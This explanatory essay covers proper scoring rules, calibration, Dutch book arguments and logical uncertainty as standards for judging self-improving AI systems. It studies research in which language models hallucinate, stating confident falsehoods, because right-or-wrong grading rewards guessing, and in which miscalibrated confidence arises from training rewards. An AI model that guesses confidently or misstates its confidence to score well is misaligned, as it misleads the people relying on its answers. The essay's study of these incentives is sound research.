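# Proper scoring rules and the logical induction criterion as specifications of good reasoning

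## What it would mean to specify good reasoning

A specification states precisely what a system must do, so that someone can judge whether the system does it. Engineers write specifications for bridges and encryption software, but good reasoning looks harder to specify. The two main candidates are proper scoring rules and the logical induction criterion, which both apply to reasoners, meaning any person or system that assigns probabilities to claims. Proper scoring rules grade stated probabilities against outcomes in such a way that a forecaster can expect its best grade by reporting what it believes. The logical induction criterion concerns beliefs about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It requires, roughly, that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited money from a reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Some computer systems now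 rewrite their own methods, and both theories bear on how a person or procedure can decide whether the rewritten version is better.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. It starts from a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then attempts tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems with automatic tests, and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from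 changes to the tools and procedures around it.

The name alludes to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, meaning its average success by some stated measure. Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement because, they write, nobody can in practice prove, without restrictive assumptions, that a change to an AI system will help. For instance, more tools ought to make a coding agent better, but a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. They therefore make each change and observe its effect.

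These designs illustrate two ways of judging an upgrade, which is a change to a reasoner's methods, made by the reasoner or someone else, to improve its reasoning. *Verifying beforehand* means establishing that the changed reasoner, or successor, meets a specification before anyone relies on it. *Scoring afterwards* means grading the successor's answers once the truth is available. A benchmark run counts as scoring afterwards even when it takes place before release, because the answers to the benchmark's questions are already known. The successor's performance on open questions still has to be inferred. Zhang and colleagues make such an inference when they explicitly assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. They have some evidence for this, since their system outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the modifications.

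### The claim that "better reasoning" has no formal statement

People often say that "better reasoning" has no formal statement, so nobody can verify that a change to a reasoning system is an improvement. Work on self-improving agents gives this claim some support. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluator*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that their search stalled when they used a fixed test, because past a certain point every candidate looked about the same. Harder tests also differ in what they measure. DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark whose makers rewrote its tasks so that models cannot have memorised them, ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 above Anthropic's Claude, while FrontierCode, another recent benchmark, tests whether code is fit to merge into a real project and ranks Claude higher. Both results can be correct, because the question of which model codes better has no answer until somebody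 chooses a measure. Iacob and colleagues conclude that deciding what improvement means is the hard half of self-improvement.

The claim conflates two complaints, that nobody can define better reasoning and that nobody can prove a given change produces it. Zhang and colleagues make only the second. Their benchmark score is exactly defined, but it may not measure what anyone wanted, and proof does not remove this doubt. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a proof of improvement as relative to a utility specification, so if the specification omits something important, the successor can be worse even when the proof is flawless.

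A vague standard of good reasoning does limited harm while a competent person can check each answer. The harm becomes serious when an AI system's successor is more capable than whoever has to approve it. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) reviews work on how an agent might reason reliably about its own future versions. It starts from what Fallenstein and Soares call the Vingean principle, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore reason abstractly, from general properties of how the successor works. Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect this principle. The work they review instead studies agents that use formal proofs about their successors. They call this the best formal model then available, but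 doubt that real agents would ever base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to two more recent systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A mistaken standard of improvement can then alter the procedure that produces every later upgrade.

### Why sorting a list is different

Sorting a list presents none of these difficulties. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as before. Anyone can check whether a particular output meets it, even for a list far too long to sort by hand. A programmer can also prove, before running a sorting program, that it will meet the specification on every list. This is the kind of proof the Vingean principle calls for, because it doesn't require predicting any particular output. A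 system replacing its sorting routine with a faster one can require such a proof and measure the new routine's speed before switching.

Programmers already work this way when they have a complete specification. *Formal Verification: The Ultimate Fitness Function* describes CryptOpt, which combines an evolutionary search for fast cryptographic code with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification. The search can generate variants blindly because their correctness is established by proof rather than judged from their track record.

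A specification for sorting mentions only the input and the output, and both are available when the program stops. An equally short specification for reasoning would be to assign probability 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one. This is precise but almost useless, because the questions most worth asking a reasoner are those whose answers nobody knows. A useful specification would set a standard for a reasoner that does not know the answer and has limited time to look for it.

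### Four things a criterion might supply

"Formal statement" can mean at least four things here, and a criterion may supply some of them without the rest.

- A *definition* states what a good reasoner is, whether or not anyone can tell which reasoners qualify.
- A *ranking* takes two reasoners, both perhaps far from ideal, and puts one above the other.
- A *test* is something that finite evidence can pass or fail: after so many answers, an examiner can return a verdict.
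- A *guarantee in advance* establishes, before use, that the reasoner meets the definition.

Defining good reasoning is different from testing for it. A benchmark ranks two agents without defining a good one, and a proof that two programs both sort correctly doesn't help us choose between them. The difference is greatest when the definition covers only the long run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the logical induction criterion, gives an example. Suppose one claim is that a certain program outputs 0 when given the number 7, and another is that it outputs 1. The claims can't both be true, but a reasoner could assign 100% to each until the day it manages to run the program. It could still satisfy a definition that only requires its beliefs to become consistent *in the limit*, after unlimited time to think, so no finite stretch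 of this behaviour would show that it fails the definition.

Even for sorting, one wrong output shows that a program fails, but only a proof can show that it will handle every list, however many tests it passes. It therefore matters to someone deciding whether to adopt an upgrade which of the four roles proper scoring rules and the logical induction criterion each fill. A definition that no one can apply to the successor being considered would resolve the philosophical complaint but not the practical one.

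### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Both criteria judge probabilities, which they treat as degrees of belief. A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident a reasoner is in a claim. One way to interpret this number is as a price. A reasoner whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

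A reasoner can be uncertain for two different reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate them with an observer who knows exactly what program a computer runs but not what it will output. If the program's input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the observer has *empirical uncertainty*, which thought alone cannot remove because someone has to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, and the observer has not done the calculation, the observer has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts already known. Thinking alone can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

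Logical uncertainty is common in mathematics. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, considers the 10^100th digit of pi, which no feasible computation can reach. Most people would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians make subtler estimates of the same sort. Before trying any divisors, they might reasonably give a large number N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. These beliefs look sensible, and a theory of good reasoning ought to explain why 1/10 is a better probability than 9/10 for a given value of the distant digit.

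Standard probability theory cannot justify this, because it rules out both answers. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, heavy snow implies snow, so nobody should be more confident of heavy snow than of snow. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that it is. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. Hence P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(B), and since the left side is 1, P(B) must be 1. Suppose instead that the digit is not a 7. Then B is a mathematical falsehood, and it implies every other falsehood, including "1 + 1 = 3", which has probability 0. So P(B) must be 0. A reasoner who says 10% breaks the law in either case. To obey it, the reasoner must already know the digit and every other logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. Garrabrant and colleagues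 trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

The requirement is also bad advice. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking, who took up the puzzle in 1967, stressed that it arises wherever one claim follows from others. *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of a first-year student who meets the formula ((p → q) → p) → p and starts to draw up its truth table. The formula is true in all four rows, so probability theory requires the student to be certain of it from the outset, but surely it is not irrational for the student to start unsure and grow more confident with each row.

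### The Dutch book argument

An argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti is an obstacle to simply dropping the offending law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example. Suppose a reasoner has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its negation. It then considers 51 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, it pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses 2 cents whether or not the claim is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss.

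The general theorem is that any violation of the probability axioms exposes a reasoner to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: a reasoner who obeys the axioms is safe from any such set, given suitable limits on the bets. Probabilities that obey the axioms are called *coherent*.

Critics have asked why the Dutch book argument should trouble a reasoner who can decline to bet. The entry *Dutch Book Arguments* reports Alan Hájek's observation that anyone open to a sure loss is equally open to a sure gain, if the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. These objections count against reading the argument as a prediction that the reasoner will lose money, but they are weaker against the reading Ramsey and de Finetti favoured, in which the bets expose an inconsistency in the reasoner's opinions.

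A reasoner who is uncertain about a logical fact is also open to a sure loss. Suppose the reasoner prices a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker can buy the ticket and collect the dollar. If it is not, the bookmaker can sell the reasoner a worthless ticket. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to choose the right side. The loss is sure only in the sense that the digit is mathematically determined, and it reveals no inconsistency that the reasoner could have noticed without doing the calculation.

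Several authors have therefore tried to weaken the standard. Pettigrew, building on Hacking, counts a loss against a reasoner only if it occurs in every situation that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, by observation or by thought. The student with the truth table then passes. On this condition alone, a reasoner who has ruled out almost nothing because it has hardly thought also passes, so Pettigrew needs a separate account, based on the expected value of further information, of when ignorance of logic is a fault. Other proposals require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when a reasoner needs them. As late as 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty* that no satisfactory theory of the subject existed.

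Coherence is an old formal statement of good reasoning. It is too demanding a standard for any limited reasoner in mathematics, but it constrains weather forecasts very little. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of no rain on every day of a long drought is coherent, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against those probabilities. Ranking that forecaster below one who gives a 5% chance of rain requires checking whether it rained.

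## How proper scoring rules rank forecasters

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. One simple rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On a dry day in the drought, the forecaster who gave rain a 99% chance gets 0.99² ≈ 0.98, and the one who gave it a 5% chance gets 0.05² = 0.0025. The average of these squares over many questions is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

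Almost any formula would rank these two forecasters correctly, but it is harder to find one that gives a forecaster no reason to misreport its beliefs. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier as the first to consider this problem. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

### Propriety

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The score it expects is

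p × (score for q if the event happens) + (1 − p) × (score for q if it does not).

A rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, q = p, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. A rule that gives every report ten points is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no reason to report honestly.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. The expected score is

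p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The choice of q does not affect p(1 − p), so a forecaster who believes p but reports q worsens their expected score by (p − q)². A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

The same algebra holds if p is the frequency with which such events happen rather than a forecaster's belief. A forecaster who reports p will then beat one who reports q by (p − q)² on average, so a rule designed to keep forecasters honest can also rank them by what they know.

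Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, is improper, though it looks just as reasonable. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, its expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. A forecaster graded this way should therefore report 1 whenever its belief is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, so a reader could not tell a 55% belief from a 99% one.

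Two other strictly proper rules are in common use, and under both a higher score is better. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), rises until q reaches p and then falls. The *spherical score*, which comes from psychology, is the probability given to what happened divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Its expected value is the length of the projection of the vector (p, 1 − p) onto the direction of (q, 1 − q). This is greatest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens only if q = p.

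| Probability given to what happened | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

The rules differ most in how they score forecasters who are confidently wrong. The Brier score for a single question cannot be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower bound. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast later.

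### Proper rules and convex curves

There are infinitely many proper rules. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper rule comes from a *convex* function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and every convex function yields a proper rule. McCarthy and Leonard Savage proved this theorem for questions with finitely many possible answers, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended it to more general questions in 2007.

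The Brier score shows why. Because it is a penalty, the bowl appears upside down, as an arch. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. If the forecaster reports 0.7 whatever p is, the penalty is 0.49 if the event does not happen and 0.09 if it does, so the expected penalty is a straight line from 0.49 at p = 0 to 0.09 at p = 1. This line is tangent to the arch at p = 0.7, where the report is honest, and lies above it everywhere else. Its height above the arch at any other p is the extra penalty the forecaster expects from reporting 0.7 instead of p.

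The construction also works in reverse. For any arch, the penalties for reporting q are the heights of the tangent at q, measured at the two edges. Since a tangent to an arch never dips below it, no false report can beat the honest one. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for these penalties. If ℓ(p) is the height of the arch and ℓ′(p) its slope, the penalty for reporting p is ℓ(p) + (1 − p)ℓ′(p) when the event happens and ℓ(p) − pℓ′(p) when it does not. For the Brier arch, these simplify to (1 − p)² and p².

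If the arch has a straight stretch, one line is tangent to it at many points, so several different reports earn the same score and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Some values of the log score are infinite, and the corresponding tangents are vertical. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) shows that the tangent construction still works there, and that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the function that generates it is strictly convex. Absolute error is not proper, because the line for a report of 0.7, which runs from 0.7 down to 0.3, cuts through the curve of honest scores instead of being tangent to it.

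### Calibration and the Murphy decomposition

People often judge forecasters by *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. A calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how calibration enters the Brier score. Sort N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Suppose group k contains n_k forecasts of probability f_k, the event happened in a fraction o_k of them, and the overall fraction is ō. Then

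Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first sum is the *calibration error*. The second sum, which is subtracted, is the *resolution term*. It measures how far the forecaster has separated cases in which the event is likely from cases in which it is not, so greater separation lowers the score. "Resolution" here does not refer to when a question resolves. The last term, the *uncertainty*, depends only on the events.

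Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to five questions, four of which turn out true, and 0.2 to five others, one of which turns out true. The calibration error is 0 because the frequencies match the forecasts. Half of the ten questions are true, and each group's frequency differs from this overall 0.5 by 0.3, so the resolution term is 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The table compares this forecaster with one who always says 0.5 and one who sorts the questions into the same groups but reports 1 and 0.

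| Reports | Calibration error | Resolution term | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts give no information about which events are more likely. The forecaster who exaggerates gets a better Brier score despite being badly calibrated, because it can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration alone is therefore a poor way to rank forecasters. A forecaster can even pass some calibration tests by choosing its forecasts strategically, without knowing anything about the subject.

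### When proper rules disagree

Propriety guarantees that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best score in the long run, but it doesn't determine how the other forecasters rank. Suppose two events both happen. Ann gave each of them 0.5, and Bob gave them 0.98 and 0.26. Ann's total Brier score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and Bob's is 0.0004 + 0.5476 = 0.548, so Ann wins. On the log score, Ann gets −1.386 and Bob gets −1.367, so Bob wins. The spherical score puts Ann ahead, by 1.41 to 1.33.

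Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose floods happen 1% of the time. Compared with a forecaster who knows the true rate, one who always says 0% has a Brier score that is worse by only 0.01² = 0.0001 per question on average, while one who always says 5% does worse by 0.04² = 0.0016. The Brier score therefore ranks the 0% forecaster higher, but the log score ranks that forecaster lower, because it drops to minus infinity at the first flood. The choice of rule affects real competitions, since the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

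A result Mark Schervish published in 1989 explains how the rules differ. In a simple example, a town official must decide whether to close a road before a possible flood. A needless closure causes a loss of t, and a flood on an open road causes a loss of 1 − t. If the probability of a flood is p, the average loss is (1 − p)t with the road closed and p(1 − t) with it open, so the official should close it when p is greater than t. The number t is the official's *decision threshold*. An official for whom floods are far worse than closures has a low threshold.

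An official's loss from acting on a forecast is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one, because it depends only on whether the forecast is above or below t. Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. If the event happens after a forecast of q, everyone whose threshold is above q fails to act and loses 1 − t, and adding up 2(1 − t) from t = q to t = 1 gives (1 − q)². The log score gives threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The spherical score gives a threshold of 50% nearly three times as much weight as thresholds near 0 or 1. The weight at t is how sharply the convex curve bends there.

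Whether Ann or Bob forecast better depends on who uses the forecasts. Officials with thresholds between 0.26 and 0.5 act on both of Ann's forecasts but miss the second event if they follow Bob. Officials with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.98 miss both events if they follow Ann and only one if they follow Bob. At other thresholds, the two forecasters are equally useful.

Sometimes one forecaster is at least as good as another for every official and better for some. In the ten-question example, an official with a threshold t between 0.2 and 0.8 who follows the reports of 0.8 and 0.2 acts needlessly once and misses one event, for a total loss of t + (1 − t) = 1. If the official follows the constant 0.5 instead, a threshold below one half leads to action on all ten questions, five times needlessly, for a loss of 5t. With a threshold above one half, the official never acts and loses 5(1 − t). Both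 losses exceed 1 for the thresholds they apply to between 0.2 and 0.8, and outside that range the two sets of forecasts lead to the same actions. No official does worse with the reports of 0.8 and 0.2, so they score at least as well under every proper rule and strictly better under every strictly proper one. A successor that beat its predecessor in this way would be the better forecaster on those questions whichever proper rule anyone chose. Many pairs of forecasters, like Ann and Bob, cannot be ordered this way.

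Kleinberg and colleagues study how well a forecaster can serve users whose thresholds it doesn't know. They measure each user's *regret*, which is how much worse the user does by acting on the forecasts than by acting on the overall frequency of the event. They prove that good calibration keeps regret low for every user, but optimising the Brier score alone does not. Their measure, U-calibration, is the largest regret under any proper rule whose scores stay within fixed bounds, which excludes the log score. They give an algorithm that keeps U-calibration to a small multiple of √T after T forecasts, a rate that no method can guarantee for ordinary calibration error. This guarantee is modest because it compares the forecaster only with the overall frequency, not with a rival forecaster.

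### What the rules leave open

A scoring rule grades individual answers but doesn't determine which questions are asked, and the choice of questions can affect scores more than any difference in skill. A forecaster who assigns 1% to each of many events that happen 1% of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without any insight into particular cases. The forecaster with reports of 0.8 and 0.2 got 0.16 on harder questions. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes this problem, but their ranking may still change on a different set if one knows more about elections and the other more about the weather.

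Propriety also gives no reason to prefer one way of weighting the questions over another. A plain average gives a question about a war the same weight as one about a football match, and it counts ten near-copies of one question ten times. The rule stays proper if an examiner multiplies the score for any question by a positive number fixed in advance, but the choice of these numbers can decide which forecaster wins.

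Proper rules also don't account for the effort behind an answer. Suppose the question is whether a distant digit of pi is odd. A reasoner who says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, and one who spends a day on the calculation gets 0. The second score is better, but it doesn't show whether the improvement was worth a day's work. If an examiner pays $1 multiplied by one minus the Brier score, the calculation earns an extra 25 cents. At $100 it earns an extra $25. Honest reporting is the best strategy in both cases, but whether the calculation is worth doing depends on the size of the payment. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, treats this as a design problem and looks for the proper rules that best encourage a forecaster to make an effort before reporting.

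### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, without asking for probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under this scheme a model should never admit ignorance, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that this helps to explain why models still *hallucinate* (state plausible falsehoods with confidence) after training meant to prevent it.

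They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so the expected score is 0.2 for an answer that is 80% likely to be right and −0.6 for one that is 60% likely. This is the road-closing problem with a single threshold. The scoring removes the reward for wild guesses, but it shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t.

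Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how right-or-wrong grading can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When the question states the credit for abstaining and the grading applies it, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

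They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard.

### Proper scores as training rewards

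Developers can also build a proper score into training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and they subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

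If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The Brier penalty alone would not encourage the model to choose that answer, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

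The log score fails even with the reward for correctness added. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

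Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Accuracy was 63.0% with the usual reward and 62.1% with the Brier term added. Adding the term reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence, from 0.37 to 0.03, and improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21.

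Murphy's decomposition helps to interpret these numbers. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain would have a Brier score of 0.37, and the model trained in the usual way did little better. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score about 0.235. A model could therefore get most of the improvement to 0.21 by knowing its overall success rate, and only a small part comes from telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

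The gains also shrank on unfamiliar material. Across six other datasets, calibration error was 0.46 after the usual training and 0.21 with the Brier term, which is still large. On these datasets the model often gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1, the kind of incoherence that a Dutch book exploits.

The proof that honesty and accuracy go together applies to the best possible model, which training may not find. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison on six sets of mathematics problems. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model. Their alternative asks the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. They penalize any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Accuracy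 recovered to 56.5% and 56.7%, and calibration error fell slightly further, from 0.22 to 0.18 and from 0.29 to 0.25.

However, the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both had a weight of 1, a model whose answer had a 50% chance of being right would maximise its expected reward by stating 40%. The models in these experiments start heavily overconfident, so lowering their confidence can improve their measured calibration, but a model that fully optimised this reward would be underconfident.

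## How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Proper scoring rules can rank two forecasters, but someone with only one forecaster to consider might want a test with a pass mark to decide whether to rely on them. Under fairly mild conditions, no such test will both pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and fail an ignorant one.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without noticing a pattern in the weather. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster says 0.5 every day. Rain falls on half of those days, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who spots the pattern and says 0 before dry days and 1 before wet ones is also perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) show that the Brier score distinguishes the two, with 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) add a third forecaster, who says 0.1 before dry days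 and 0.9 before wet ones. This forecaster fails the calibration test, because it never rains after a forecast of 0.1, but its forecasts are far more useful than a constant 0.5.

A tester could expose the constant forecaster by checking calibration on odd and even days separately. But if the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and then two rainy days, the constant forecaster passes that check too, and the tester needs another check for days that follow two dry days.

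### Calibration without knowledge

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who reports the true probability every day will, with probability 1, be calibrated in the long run. On the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the chance is 70%, so the frequency of rain on those days approaches 70%. This holds even if each day's weather depends on the weather before it. With enough data, an informed forecaster will almost never fail a calibration test.

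A test can also pass an ignorant forecaster. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with an easier test, which requires only that the average forecast be close to the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes. It forecasts 1 when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive and 0.5 when it is zero. From the first day on, the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency. In effect, the forecaster says 0.5 on the first day and then always predicts with certainty that yesterday's weather will repeat. If rainy and dry days alternate, it is wrong every day after the first and still passes.

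Calibration is harder to fake, because the frequency has to match within each group of equal forecasts. No fixed rule can guarantee this. An opponent who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 0.5, so every forecast would be at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain that followed it. But Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who chooses its forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on every possible sequence. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but has to choose today's weather before the forecaster makes the random draw. Several journals rejected the paper, saying the result could not be true.

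*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, using a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker, who chooses the weather and may randomise. Suppose first that the rainmaker has to reveal its strategy. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. When it announces 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck adds an error of at most about 5 points, so it rains on between 60% and 80% of them. The forecaster can therefore keep its calibration error to about 10 points against any strategy it knows.

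The next step uses the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers two-player games in which each player has finitely many options and may randomise among them. Suppose a player can secure some result against any opposing strategy if told that strategy in advance. Then the player also has a single strategy that secures the same result against every opposing strategy. This doesn't follow from logic alone, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of every child. Matching pennies shows why the player may need to randomise. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. That player can win at least half the time against any strategy known in advance. If the player chooses by a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can win every round, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the time against any opponent.

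In the weather game, the theorem guarantees the forecaster one randomised strategy that works against every rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. His proof shows only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have constructed explicit ones. Adding more checks does not stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a 2003 result that a forecaster can eventually pass calibration checks simultaneously on every subsequence of days that a computer program could pick out.

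### Sandroni's theorem

Other tests share calibration's weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered any test that ends in a pass or fail after a fixed number of days and that *passes the truth*. At a level of 95%, for example, passing the truth means that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever process generates the weather. Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with at least that probability on every sequence of outcomes. The proof has four steps.

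1. The rainmaker picks a sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster picks a *theory*, a rule that gives a probability of rain after every possible history. The forecaster gets 1 point if it passes the test and 0 if it fails.
2. Suppose the rainmaker reveals the odds with which it will choose each sequence. These odds define a process that generates weather, with a definite probability of rain after each history.
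3. The forecaster announces exactly those probabilities. They are the true ones for this process, so the forecaster passes with a probability of at least 95%.
4. The forecaster therefore has a reply worth at least 0.95 points to every known strategy. By a version of the minimax theorem that allows for infinitely many options, it has one randomised strategy worth 0.95 points against all of them, including every fixed sequence.

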